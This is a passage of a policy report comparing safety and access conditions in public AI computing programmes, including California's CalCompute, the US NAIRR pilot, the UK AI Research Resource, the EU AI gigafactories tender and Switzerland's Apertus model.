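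On safety, the group plans to ask whether someone could use the system maliciously, what safeguards should apply to users' computing jobs, and how to keep people from using the platform to turn open-weight models against the public. It also plans to run adversarial tests, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. These questions go further than the statute, but they remain unanswered. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Coalition Research* page marks both governance and rules for use as research in progress.

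The appeal claims a "mandate" to write the report, but the statute gives that task to members appointed by three public authorities. The report the Legislature receives in January will therefore be advice from a private group. It may be good advice, but the statute does not require this group to include labour and consumer representatives, as it does for the appointed members.

Public computing in California may also grow without CalCompute. The University of California and the community colleges are discussing whether to expand the AI systems that some campuses already run, according to Echelman. The statute requires the consortium to place CalCompute within the university as far as possible. But the CalCompute section will not govern systems that the university builds on its own.

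### Turning the cluster towards safety testing

The Government Operations Agency has proposed a more definite safety role for CalCompute. In September 2026, Newsom asked the agency to consider several changes to AI safety law, including auditors stationed inside AI laboratories and a "kill switch" for frontier models (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). His request did not cover public computing, but the agency's report of 16 November recommended CalCompute as a publicly owned resource that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks.

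The money would come from a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. These are outside bodies that assess AI for safety risks under a September 2026 law (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Newsom's order gives the agency until May 2027 to publish the criteria for these organisations to apply for approval, so the surcharge could raise little before then.

SB 53 provides for a computing cluster to serve people who cannot afford computing. Under the agency's plan, it would also help outsiders check the work of large companies. This would meet a practical need, since thorough testing of a big model takes a lot of computing. But testers also need access to the model, which the cluster cannot provide if a company keeps the weights to itself. The proposal by itself also would not put any conditions on other users of the cluster.

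The surcharge's revenue would depend largely on what the Legislature does with the agency's other recommendations. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. If that became law, the surcharge would raise more because many more developers would pay verification fees. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would still have to appropriate the proceeds for CalCompute, but they could do so in the same bill because SB 53 accepts an appropriation in any "other measure".

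Romo supports the agency's recommendations but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what his group wants. The group's larger aim is to give communities some sense of control over private AI companies.

Federal opposition to state AI laws threatens CalCompute less than it threatens the rest of SB 53. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* recounts. The order calls for a draft federal law that would override state rules but exempt certain subjects, including AI computing and data-centre infrastructure. Congress could ignore that exemption, but a state that builds a computer is mainly spending its own money, and courts have generally given states more freedom as owners and buyers than as regulators. A safety condition in CalCompute's access agreements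 might therefore survive a federal law that overrode the same condition in a statute for companies, which would be a good reason to include one if California builds the cluster.

### Empire AI

New York funded its machines first. Governor Kathy Hochul launched Empire AI, a shared computing centre for the state's universities, in 2024. The coalition puts Empire AI's budget at $400 million and calls it the closest American counterpart to CalCompute. It also belongs to Romo's consortium.

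Hochul presented the centre as a way to promote "responsible" AI research for the public good. Like California's four adjectives, "responsible" describes an aim but does not specify who must test a model, who reads the results or what happens if the results are bad. The member universities have their own research rules, and a researcher who broke them could presumably lose access to the machines. But universities developed most of those rules to protect human subjects, laboratory workers and computer networks, and a project could satisfy them all without anyone measuring what its model can do. New York at least has a working system that will need more public money, and its legislators could attach a safety condition to the next grant.

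## NAIRR: safety conditions on access to computing time

CalCompute has no machines yet, but NAIRR, its federal counterpart, has been granting time since 2024 on computers that federal agencies and companies supply. A safety condition on that time would apply to the person training or altering a model, and the provider could enforce it by closing the account.

### From a study to a standing programme

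NAIRR began as a study ordered by Congress, which told the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to set up a task force on a shared national resource for AI research. Its 12 members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computing, data and other resources. The task force wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

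NSF started on a much smaller scale. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, according to the agency's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. The pilot opened in January 2024. Fourteen other federal agencies took part, along with 28 private partners that donated resources such as cloud computing and access to their models. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, by NSF's count.

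The CREATE AI Act would have put NAIRR into permanent law. As introduced in 2023, it would have made NAIRR's operator set requirements on privacy, ethics, safety and trustworthiness, review applications against them, and audit the research. It would also have set aside a significant share of computing time for projects on those subjects. Congress did not pass it before the end of 2024, and sponsors introduced a new version in the House in 2025. The pilot has meanwhile run on agency budgets and donations, so most of its conditions of access are policies NSF can change without a vote in Congress.

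President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept NAIRR, and his administration's AI Action Plan recommended a long-term version that July. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure. The new operations centre will run it day to day. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre under a five-year, $35 million award (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

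That averages $7 million a year, against the $55 million to $65 million a year that the task force had budgeted for coordination and management. The comparison is a little unfair, because NSF still pays separate teams to do much of the pilot's work. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, provides no money for it to buy or operate the main computers, or to run the competitions that decide which ones join. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and can stop paying if priorities change or funds run short.

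The centre is also connected to the Genesis Mission, a separate programme that Trump launched in November 2025 under the Energy Department's leadership to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, the centre's deputy director, told Bruch that the centre is aligned with the mission because it gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training. She mentioned no shared safety rules. The Energy Department had already been lending machines to NAIRR, and eight of the pilot's first 35 projects ran on them.

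### Safety as a subject of research

NAIRR's clearest safety commitment concerned research topics. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first round of applications, in early 2024, gave priority to projects "advancing Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI". Examples included testing AI systems, controlling bias, and making models easier to interpret and harder to attack. The first of the six review criteria was how well a project fit this theme.

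Giving computing time to safety researchers is different from requiring researchers to work safely. A team studying attacks on language models would have scored well on the theme, even though its work could be hazardous, because testing a defence usually means building the attack. It would have had priority over a team identifying crop pests, whose work would have posed very little danger. The instructions did not require either team to describe its precautions.

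The pilot made safety a research priority but left plenty of room for other work. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions language model safety, deepfake detection and privacy, but also permafrost mapping, aquatic science and crop pests. It doesn't give the number of safety projects, and NSF's announcement of the operations centre doesn't give the number among the 800 projects that followed. The pilot publishes each project's title and abstract, so anyone could count the safety projects, but the result would depend heavily on the definition of safety. Securing medical images against tampering, for example, would count if the definition included data security, but not if it were limited to dangerous abilities in models.

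The wording of the priority changed several times. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, an Energy Department centre that supplies some of the machines, lists the focus areas for the second call in its *NAIRR Program*. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training session for applicants, gives the revised list.

| Document | Wording | Prominence |
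|---|---|---|
| Task force plan, January 2023 | "advance trustworthy AI" | One of four goals |
| First call, early 2024 | "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" | Lead theme |
| Call opened in May 2024 (ALCF) | "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" | One of 13 focus areas |
| Revised list, September 2025 (Michael and Middelkoop) | "AI interpretability, security and trust" | Part of one of six focus areas |
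| Terms for the operations centre, September 2025 | "AI interpretability, security, and trust" | One of four goals |

The largest drop in safety's prominence seems to have come in May 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to the order's revocation. By September 2025, however, the word "safety" had disappeared. NSF had also written in 2024 of expanding AI research "in a manner that protects privacy, civil rights and civil liberties", and the four goals of 2025 contain no such phrase.

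The change may have little practical effect on researchers. Work on interpretability or on attacks still fits the list, and the pilot's example projects still include "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust". Researchers studying whether models try to escape human control might have a harder time, because they would have to present their work as a matter of security or trust. The change did not relax any rules on user conduct, since the priority had never included any.

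### An application from start to finish

Suppose that in early 2026 a university chemist wants to fine-tune an open-weight model to suggest new drug molecules. But a model that has learned to screen out toxic molecules can also help someone search for them.

Under the rules in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), the chemist is eligible if the project involves AI and everyone on it works through an eligible organisation based in the United States. Some companies may also qualify. Citizenship matters only for a few of the machines.

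The chemist then writes a proposal of up to three pages covering the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing needed, the support needed from staff, and the team's experience. In the part on support, applicants must mention any restrictions on access, such as those on export-controlled code or personal health records. This is the closest item to a question about risk, and the answer helps a provider choose a suitable machine and handle the material properly. The chemist does not have to explain how the finished model could cause harm, or what the team would do about it.

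At least two reviewers read each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. They judge its fit with the focus areas, its readiness and feasibility, the need for the resources, the team's knowledge, and the size of the request. Michael and Middelkoop's advice suggests that the size of the request causes a lot of trouble. They warn applicants to "show your math" and compare the reviewer to someone grading a maths problem.

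One of the requests labeled "excellent" came from a community website with around a million unique users a month. Its managers wanted $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o to run language model applications for those users for a year. The example covers only the resource estimate, which justifies the number of tokens in detail. It would be unfair to expect a safety plan there, but the standard outline has no other section for one. Reviewers could therefore approve an AI service for a million people without learning how its managers planned to deal with false or harmful answers.

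Next, a committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the approved projects to machines. The chemist should hear back within three months and can start one to three weeks later. A smaller start-up request covers up to three months on one resource. It needs only an online form, with an optional page of explanation, and takes about two weeks to review.

The terms the chemist accepts depend on the machine. Many of the university supercomputers in NAIRR also take users through ACCESS, an older NSF allocation programme, and ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) is a good example of the usual conditions, though it does not necessarily cover every NAIRR award. Users must accept it again every 12 months. They agree, among other things, to:

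- keep their accounts secure and immediately report any suspected breach
- obey the law, including export controls and health privacy rules
- avoid using the machines for financial gain
- do only work that is consistent with their approved request.

The provider, the project's lead researcher and the organisation that granted access can each suspend or end a user's access. ACCESS also keeps logs for monitoring and security, and will report illegal activity to the authorities. The policy counts as a binding duty under the four questions because it identifies the user, the conduct, the people who can act and the penalty. But its rules mostly concern the security of the machines and the legality of the work. The chemist could follow every rule and still produce a model that is very good at designing poisons, and the policy does not require anyone to find out what a model can do.

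When the project ends, the chemist must make the results openly available. This condition usually serves science well, and it lets outsiders check the work. For the drug model, though, it creates pressure to publish the weights. Under the 2024 instructions, leaders of projects likely to produce commercially valuable inventions could instead go directly to a provider that accommodates them. The instructions included no similar option for results that are dangerous to publish. NSF staff might well agree to hold something back if a worried researcher asked, but the researcher would have to think to ask.

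One reason for such light conditions may be that few NAIRR projects could train a frontier model. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's "excellent" examples requested 50,000 hours on recent chips such as Nvidia's A100 or H100, along with time on a second type of processor. The H100, the faster of the two, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in AI training, so those hours would come to no more than about

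50,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations,

which is less than a five-hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the duties in California's SB 1047 would have begun. That is reassuring about new models built from nothing. It is less reassuring about the chemist, who starts from a capable model that somebody else has already trained and needs only a small amount of computing to change it.

A better condition could rely largely on existing rules. Users already promise to keep to their approved request, and providers can cut off their access if they don't. If proposals had to describe possible misuse and what the team would test before releasing a model, those commitments would become part of the approved request, and providers could cut off users who broke them. Most applicants could answer in a sentence. Reviewers would need some help with difficult cases, since an expert in computing may know little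 about toxicology. The operations centre must submit a plan for handling allocations within 12 months of its award, which would be a convenient time for NSF to make the change.

### The ethics review and secure zone in the 2023 plan

The task force had recommended closer scrutiny of projects than the pilot adopted. Under its plan, NAIRR's operator would write criteria for judging proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Federal overseers would review the criteria, and the operator would publish them. Every user would have to complete training on these subjects before getting access and every year afterward. The plan also included a confidential way to report concerns about research integrity.

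An Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members would help write the criteria, evaluate how award holders used the resource, and handle complaints. The task force called it an oversight board as well as an advisory one, but gave it little independence. The operator would choose the members after an open call and with advice from federal officials, and the board would report to the operator's managers. Its written guidance would also go to the federal overseers, which would make the advice harder to ignore. The plan did not give the board power to refuse a project. The board would be required to meet only twice a year, so it could hardly have read every proposal, and staff would have had to apply the criteria.

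The chemist's proposal might have passed this review easily because it uses no personal data and discriminates against nobody. The board's remit included "AI risks and blind spots", and an alert member could have raised the question of poisons under that heading. But the task force asked for experts in privacy, civil rights and ethics, and did not mention weapons or biosecurity.

The plan also divided NAIRR into two zones. NAIRR-Open would put ease of use first, for ordinary research and teaching. NAIRR-Secure would hold sensitive material, such as health records and confidential government data, behind stricter controls. The task force recommended a security framework called the Five Safes, which covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. In this framework, "safe outputs" means checking that nothing leaving the system discloses protected information, rather than limiting what a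 model may produce.

However, the same design could be useful for severe-risk research. Its approved projects, vetted users, monitored access and controls on what leaves the zone are close to what a laboratory would want for studying a dangerous model. The operator would have to extend the exit controls from data to model weights and hazardous results.

Parts of the secure zone now exist. When the pilot launched, NSF put the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department in charge of NAIRR Secure, a strand meant to assemble examples of privacy-preserving resources, according to ciplawyer.cn's *AI Research Pilot Launched by NSF with USPTO as Partner* (2024). By January 2026, the list Dahan and colleagues presented included a secure environment for statistically analyzing federal data.

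The ethics board does not appear in NSF's programme description for the operations centre. The centre must set "appropriate security requirements" for users, partners and resources, and its leaders need experience in cybersecurity and research security. It must also convene an independent forum for users, while NSF "may" form an advisory board for the whole programme. NSF wants the centre to measure its success against all four of NAIRR's goals, including security and trust, but the measures it suggests, such as the number of users, patents, start-ups and conference papers, would not show whether a NAIRR project had caused or avoided harm.

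### Dependence on private vendors

As early as 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two organisations that research the social effects of technology, raised a different concern about NAIRR. They told the task force that a national resource would probably rent much of its infrastructure from the large cloud companies, so public money meant to spread power over AI would strengthen the firms that already held it.

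The task force's plan partly answers this criticism by calling for a mix of public machines and commercial services from many providers. Federal agencies would select them through funding competitions, with a new round of investment every two years. NAIRR's operator would publish reports on why it kept or dropped each provider. Supporters can also reply that a researcher who needs computing this year is better off with a company's cloud than with nothing.

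The pilot has used both kinds of provider. In January 2026, the federally supported systems on Dahan and colleagues' list included five university machines with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100 or related Grace Hopper chips. By comparison, the EU wants at least 75,000 accelerators in each of its smaller gigafactories. The university machines are publicly owned, but the pilot still depends on one chipmaker, Nvidia. Some smaller systems let researchers try alternatives from firms such as Intel and Cerebras.

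The donated services have been less dependable. The cloud platforms of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause" in September 2025 and still were four months later. Neither set of slides gives the reason, but ALCF had warned that resources might leave the pilot once projects had used up a donor's contribution. Donors can also influence the research agenda. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* describes an offer from Microsoft of up to $3.5 million in cloud credits in 2025 for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Researchers with other interests could not use the offer. This supports the critics' point about dependence. It is weaker evidence that NAIRR has entrenched the companies, because it doesn't show whether researchers go on to buy the services they first used for free.

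The dependence matters especially for safety research. Every provider has a seat on the matching committee, so a company may see a proposal to look for faults in its own products. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. This protects someone who studies an open-weight model on a university machine, but not someone who needs donated access to a closed model, which only its owner can supply.

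Donors also set their own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models for weapons or cyberattacks, and a NAIRR user with donated access would normally have to accept those policies. A researcher may therefore face more specific safety rules when using a private model than when using a public supercomputer. These rules add protection for most projects, but they can obstruct a researcher who needs to provoke dangerous answers to study them, and the company decides whether to make an exception.

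### The UK's AI Research Resource

Britain has linked public computing to safety testing more directly. Its AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. When the government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), it promised the institute priority access to the resource. A public body with expertise in severe risk can therefore run large experiments without first persuading a panel that they fit the year's focus areas.

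The American pilot's rules reserve no time for a body of this kind, and safety researchers compete with all other applicants. The task force proposed letting the operator's director or leadership team control 5 to 10 per cent of NAIRR's resources for urgent or unusual needs, giving COVID-19 research as an example. If somebody discovered a dangerous ability in a widely used open-weight model, the operations centre could use such a reserve to give a team computing time within days. Under the pilot's ordinary timetable, the team might wait three months.

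The institute's priority access to the British machines puts no conditions on other users. A university group could be running the chemist's project on the same supercomputer, and the institute would have no particular reason to know. If applicants had to declare hazardous work, the institute's staff could advise on the few cases that needed it. This would also solve the problem of finding reviewers who understand the risk.

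## EU AI gigafactories: safety terms in site selection and funding

Whereas NAIRR lends researchers time on existing machines, public bodies in the EU plan to buy time in AI gigafactories that private consortia have yet to build. The public bodies can therefore still set safety terms at every stage, from site selection to the rules for users. The law and the tender specifications go into great detail on foreign control and cybersecurity, but much less on what customers may train.

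### From AI factories to gigafactories

The EU already has AI factories, public supercomputing centres equipped for AI and staffed to help researchers and small firms use them. EuroHPC JU counts 19 in 16 countries, along with 13 "antennas", national centres that link local users to a factory elsewhere. The investment totals €2.6 billion. Small firms can apply for computing time through the Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale schemes, according to connic's *EU AI Gigafactories* (2026).

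Under a decision by EuroHPC JU (2024), organisations that host these machines sign a standard agreement, and the Governing Board must approve any change to it. The Board could therefore add a safety clause to every new agreement with a single vote.

The AI factories can mainly develop mid-sized models, according to the introduction to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the law behind the gigafactories. A gigafactory is meant to handle very large models from development to "large-scale inference" (running a finished model for many users at once). It needs at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factory, JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC JU rates as equivalent to about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

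In February 2025 the EU announced three to five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, as part of InvestAI, a drive to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI (BeBeez, *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative*, 2025). By June, 76 groups had expressed interest (BeBeez). The tender now allows up to seven sites, in two sizes.

| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
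|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in the first phase | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

These sizes measure computing power, not the number of chips. EuroHPC JU scores the H100 at 1 and each chip in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system at 7.26, so a large site would need about 13,800 of the newer chips.

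EuroHPC JU estimates the investment at €4 billion to €5 billion or more per site, so the firm EU commitment covers at most 5 per cent of the cost. Participating countries must at least match that commitment. The money for expansion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. In either phase, the EU's contribution cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. The consortium must cover the rest and the running costs.

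The regulation would have allowed the EU to help pay for the equipment and own a proportionate share of it for at least five years. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU expected to let bidders choose between this shared ownership and a guaranteed purchase of computing time. The final tender offers only the guaranteed purchase, so the EU will have only the powers of a customer.

Public authorities receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board, which represents the European Commission and the participating countries, sets the conditions for using the EU's share. Small firms working on innovations and public bodies can use that share free of charge. The consortium sells the remaining time commercially.

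### What the terms require

The regulation and the tender specifications contain the following terms on security, foreign control and trustworthy AI. The "public governance body" in the table is a committee for each site, made up of representatives of the Commission and the countries that help fund the site.

| Term | Who is bound | Check or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| An EU-controlled organisation coordinates the consortium, and the site is in a member state | Operator | EuroHPC JU rejects bids that fail |
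| Core data and technical operations stay in the EU, under EU jurisdiction | Operator; large cloud customers may be exempt for their own services | Scored in the bid, then a duty under the contract |
| Screening of all requests for access | Operator | Scored in the bid; the governance body monitors it |
| Approval of foreign access agreements that raise security concerns | Operator, and in effect the foreign customer | No agreement without the governance body's consent |
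| Cybersecurity and physical security, with extra measures for sensitive work | Operator | Scored in the bid, then a duty under the contract |
| Compliance with data protection law and the AI Act | Operator, for its own activities | Scored in the bid; regulators enforce the laws |
| AI guardrails, compliance tools and auditing tools for customers | Nobody has to use them | Extra points for bidders who offer good ones |
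| Yearly audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time | Operator | Goes to the Governing Board |
| A facility "governed by European values" | Nobody | None |

Neither the regulation nor the criteria for scoring bids include an ethics review of customers' projects or a test of whether a customer's model has dangerous abilities.

The safety term in the table that requires compliance with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is weaker than it may look. The act mainly regulates those who supply or use AI models and systems, so a consortium that only rented out chips could comply without much effort. It would have more to do if it also offered finished models as a service, which EuroHPC JU wants every site to do for public users from the day it opens. The tender adds little for companies that train models at the site, because they have whatever duties the act gives them anyway.

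The screening requirement comes closest to the customer checks in California's SB 1047. The requirement covers the whole site "without exception", so the operator must also screen the end users of any hyperscalers (very large cloud companies) that lease part of it. Otherwise, a hyperscaler could bring in customers whom nobody at the site had vetted.

Unlike SB 1047, the specifications leave the design of the screening to the bidders. EuroHPC JU requires a "robust" mechanism but does not list the questions to ask or the uses to refuse. It is mainly worried about customers who could threaten the EU's strategic interests or autonomy. A bidder could plausibly meet the requirement by checking names against a sanctions list and confirming who owns each company. A more careful bidder might earn some credit for proposing to ask every large customer what it plans to train and how it will test the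 result.

The public governance body monitors the types of users and how the operator screens them, but under the specifications it "may suggest" improvements and cannot impose them. It can veto only foreign access agreements that raise concerns, major changes of ownership or finance, and significant changes in the site's strategic purpose. For example, if a non-EU company wanted to train a model that was very good at hacking into power stations, the governance body could refuse the agreement because of the threat to Europe's security, but the regulation does not give it the same power over an EU company.

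### How much safety counts in the competition

EuroHPC JU will give each eligible bid a final score out of 100. Half of it comes from a quality score, a quarter from the site's scale and services, and a quarter from price. Technical merit makes up 40 per cent of the quality score. Within technical merit, "Quality of service, including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness" is worth 15 points out of 100, so its weight in the final score is

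0.5 × 0.4 × 15 = 3 points out of 100.

A bid needs 9 of the 15 points to stay in the competition, so going from a bare pass to full marks would add only 1.2 points to the final score. A bidder for a medium site could gain as much by adding 6,000 H100 equivalents (about 830 of the newest Nvidia chips) to one of the two phases. A bid can earn up to 12.5 points in total for the size of its site.

Very little of this score concerns the safety of AI models. As evidence of trustworthiness, bidders must describe their system for managing information security, their encryption, and their plan for adopting cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. These security measures don't affect what a model's rightful owner does with it. Evaluators also consider user support, staffing and customer screening under trustworthiness. Another 15 technical points go to benchmark results, such as how quickly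 the machines train a model or produce text.

Bidders can earn up to 25 of the 100 points for scale and services by offering ready-to-use AI services, which EuroHPC JU intends mainly for public administrations and small firms. In scoring these services, evaluators will consider guardrails, safety compliance tools and auditing mechanisms, along with the quality and variety of the models on offer. Good guardrails could make a town hall's chatbot less likely to reveal personal information, but they would not affect customers who rent only the hardware and install their own software.

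Five to seven independent technical experts and three to six financial experts will advise on the bids. EuroHPC JU wants technical experts with knowledge relevant to the call, but the specifications do not require any of the experts to know how to test frontier models.

### From the bid to a training run

A consortium that wants to build a large site, such as a telecoms company, a data-centre builder and a pension fund, must first show that an EU-controlled organisation will coordinate the project. EU officials examine that organisation's ownership. The host country must already have promised its share of the money. The partners also need a combined average yearly turnover above €200 million and experience of building and running a data centre, even quite a small one, but they do not need experience of hosting dangerous AI research.

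If the bid succeeds, the consortium signs a framework contract and a first order for computing time. It then has up to 18 months to open the site. Public payments begin only after the site passes a technical audit, which checks that it is ready to operate.

The regulation lists what the agreement with the operator must contain, including terms on ownership, EU scrutiny for strategic and security purposes, foreign users, service quality and liability. The list doesn't include testing customers' models or reporting dangerous results, but it is only a minimum, so the EU could add such terms to the agreement.

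The site's first customer is a start-up in Lyon, which wants free public computing time to train a large model that finds flaws in software. The start-up is eligible because it is in the EU and working on an innovation, but it must also meet the Governing Board's conditions for using the EU's share. The board could require it to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks, and to show someone the results before publishing the model. The board could include this in the specific rules that the regulation requires it to write for projects "related to security", but the regulation does not require it to consider how a model could be misused.

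The second customer, a German software company, rents its computing time from an American hyperscaler that has leased 20,000 chips at the site. The board's conditions do not apply because this is commercial time. The gigafactory's screening still applies, but the hyperscaler may keep "operational autonomy" over its part of the site, and the operator would probably rely on the hyperscaler for much of the information it needs. Because the software company is German, its access seems unlikely to need the governance body's approval.

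Once training begins, neither the regulation nor the specifications require anyone to check what either customer's model can do, though the operator must watch for intruders and leaks. By 31 January each year, the operator must also send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how people used the EU's computing time in the previous year. The report would cover the start-up in Lyon but not the hyperscaler's customer. If the start-up published its model in March, the board might not read about the project until the following January.

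The EU has strong means of enforcing a safety term if it writes one. It pays in instalments over five years, and money for the second phase depends partly on whether the consortium has met its contractual obligations. At a large site, up to €800 million of EU money could be at stake, plus at least as much from participating countries. The threat of withholding this money would work better against an operator that neglected its screening than against a customer who had already left with the model weights.

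The Governing Board could start with the EU's own computing time, where it can set conditions without changing the regulation. It could require every project above a certain size to submit a plan for testing the finished model, and ask a specialist body to read the plans for the riskiest projects. This rule would not cover most of the machine's computing time. Even if countries match the EU's maximum contribution, the public purchase will be worth about a third of the cost of the equipment, and the site's total income must also cover running costs and a profit. To cover commercial customers too, the EU would need to put the same condition in its contract with the operator or in general law.

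Bidders might object that this would drive customers to data centres whose operators ask fewer questions. The concern is serious for a project that depends on commercial income, but a condition that applied only to very large training runs would affect few customers, and they would have trouble finding as much computing power elsewhere in Europe.

### Open frontier models

The EU also wants to use public computing time to create powerful models that anyone can use. Under the regulation, EuroHPC JU may give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", but it must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition. In the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, European teams similarly compete for supercomputer time to build a large open model.

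The regulation describes the intended models as "major drivers of innovation" and requires their developers to make them widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. It does not require a safety test before release. The rules of an individual competition could add one, since the organisers choose who receives the computing time and can set conditions without regulating the whole industry.

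Under the current site rules, a consortium can win points for protecting customers' models from theft with encryption, guards and vetted staff, but under the rules for open models, a competition winner would publish the finished weights. The most useful precaution for an open model is to test it before release and give someone the power to delay publication if the results are bad.

EuroHPC JU could make a testing requirement manageable for small teams by reserving part of each winner's computing time for safety tests and paying outside specialists to help. Winners would have to accept that a model might not be fit to publish in full, which is awkward in a competition meant to produce open models. The rules could let a winner offer a risky model through a monitored service, at least until the developers had dealt with the problem.

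### Bids, money and timetable in late 2026

The Council approved the amended regulation on 9 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives go-ahead for first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’*, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Commission planned to open the official call in the first quarter of 2026 but did not open it until 30 July.

The tender specifications set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU planned to select the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months (*EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). It now lists 4 February 2027 as the last deadline, so the selection will probably come later than planned. No sites have been selected yet, so there are no customers to screen.

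Eighteen member states have joined EuroHPC JU in buying computing time, according to BTW Media, which stresses that seven sites is a maximum, not a guarantee. The Commission has letters of intent with the chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, but these are not orders. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reports that France plans to contribute €100 million. That would equal the EU's first payment for one medium site and half its payment for a large one.

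The delay gives the EU a little more time to improve the terms. Changing the scoring so late would be unfair to consortia that have already prepared bids of up to 300 pages, but the Governing Board can still write the conditions for public computing time. The second-phase contracts will also follow only when the next budget provides money.

### Sovereignty and its critics

The official case for gigafactories is mainly about sovereignty and industrial strength. In its 2025 proposal, the European Commission argued that they would serve the public interest by giving Europe enough computing power to develop the next generation of AI for science, government and industry. Trustworthiness is also prominent in the publicity. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* describes the plan as the world's largest public-private partnership for developing trustworthy AI.

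The strongest link between sovereignty and safety is jurisdiction. If a company trains a dangerous model at a site in the EU, European authorities can inspect the building, question the staff and, with the right legal powers, stop the machines. This would be harder if the company rented computing time in Texas. The advantage could matter a great deal in an emergency, but only if the authorities know about the model, and the current terms give them few ways to find out.

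Most critics focus on who will benefit from the public money. Lockwood thinks the gigafactories look more like a subsidy for private enterprise than a traditional public computing programme, because public funds cover at most about a third of the capital cost and industry leads the projects. The main concern in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) is that European demand for computing power may be too low to keep the sites in business, so consortia are likely to turn to the American companies whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. Another is that Europe's AI developers may not need computing on this scale at all. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the chips will still be American.

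*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 firms, supports the gigafactory programme but asks that capacity be reserved for European organisations and that others need prior approval.

The European Court of Auditors found in 2024, before the programme began, that the Commission had increased spending on AI research without attracting much more private money. A guaranteed public purchase partly addresses this, since investors know some of their income in advance.

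The tender also addresses some of the criticism about hyperscalers. Bidders must present a plan, with dates, for gaining more European customers, and are expected to have European-controlled software running the site within four years of opening. EuroHPC JU accepts that hyperscalers may be needed at first to make the sites commercially viable. This is a reasonable compromise if European customers later replace them, but a consortium that depends on one hyperscaler for most of its income may be reluctant to do so.

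Replacing American customers with European ones would not necessarily make the models safer. Some large American companies have published policies on testing their most capable models, while a European start-up might have no such policy and few staff to write one. If the EU wants its own developers to fill the gigafactories, it will need to make sure somebody tests their models.

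## Apertus: how Switzerland's public model was made and tested for safety

A Swiss team trained Apertus, a large model, on a public supercomputer and published its data, code and test results. Outsiders can therefore follow its safety work from the original web pages to the finished chatbot. The team focused mostly on using training data lawfully and keeping the model from reciting it. It did much less to prevent deliberate misuse, partly because it thinks the safeguards inside an open model are too easy to remove.

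### Builders, funding and mandate

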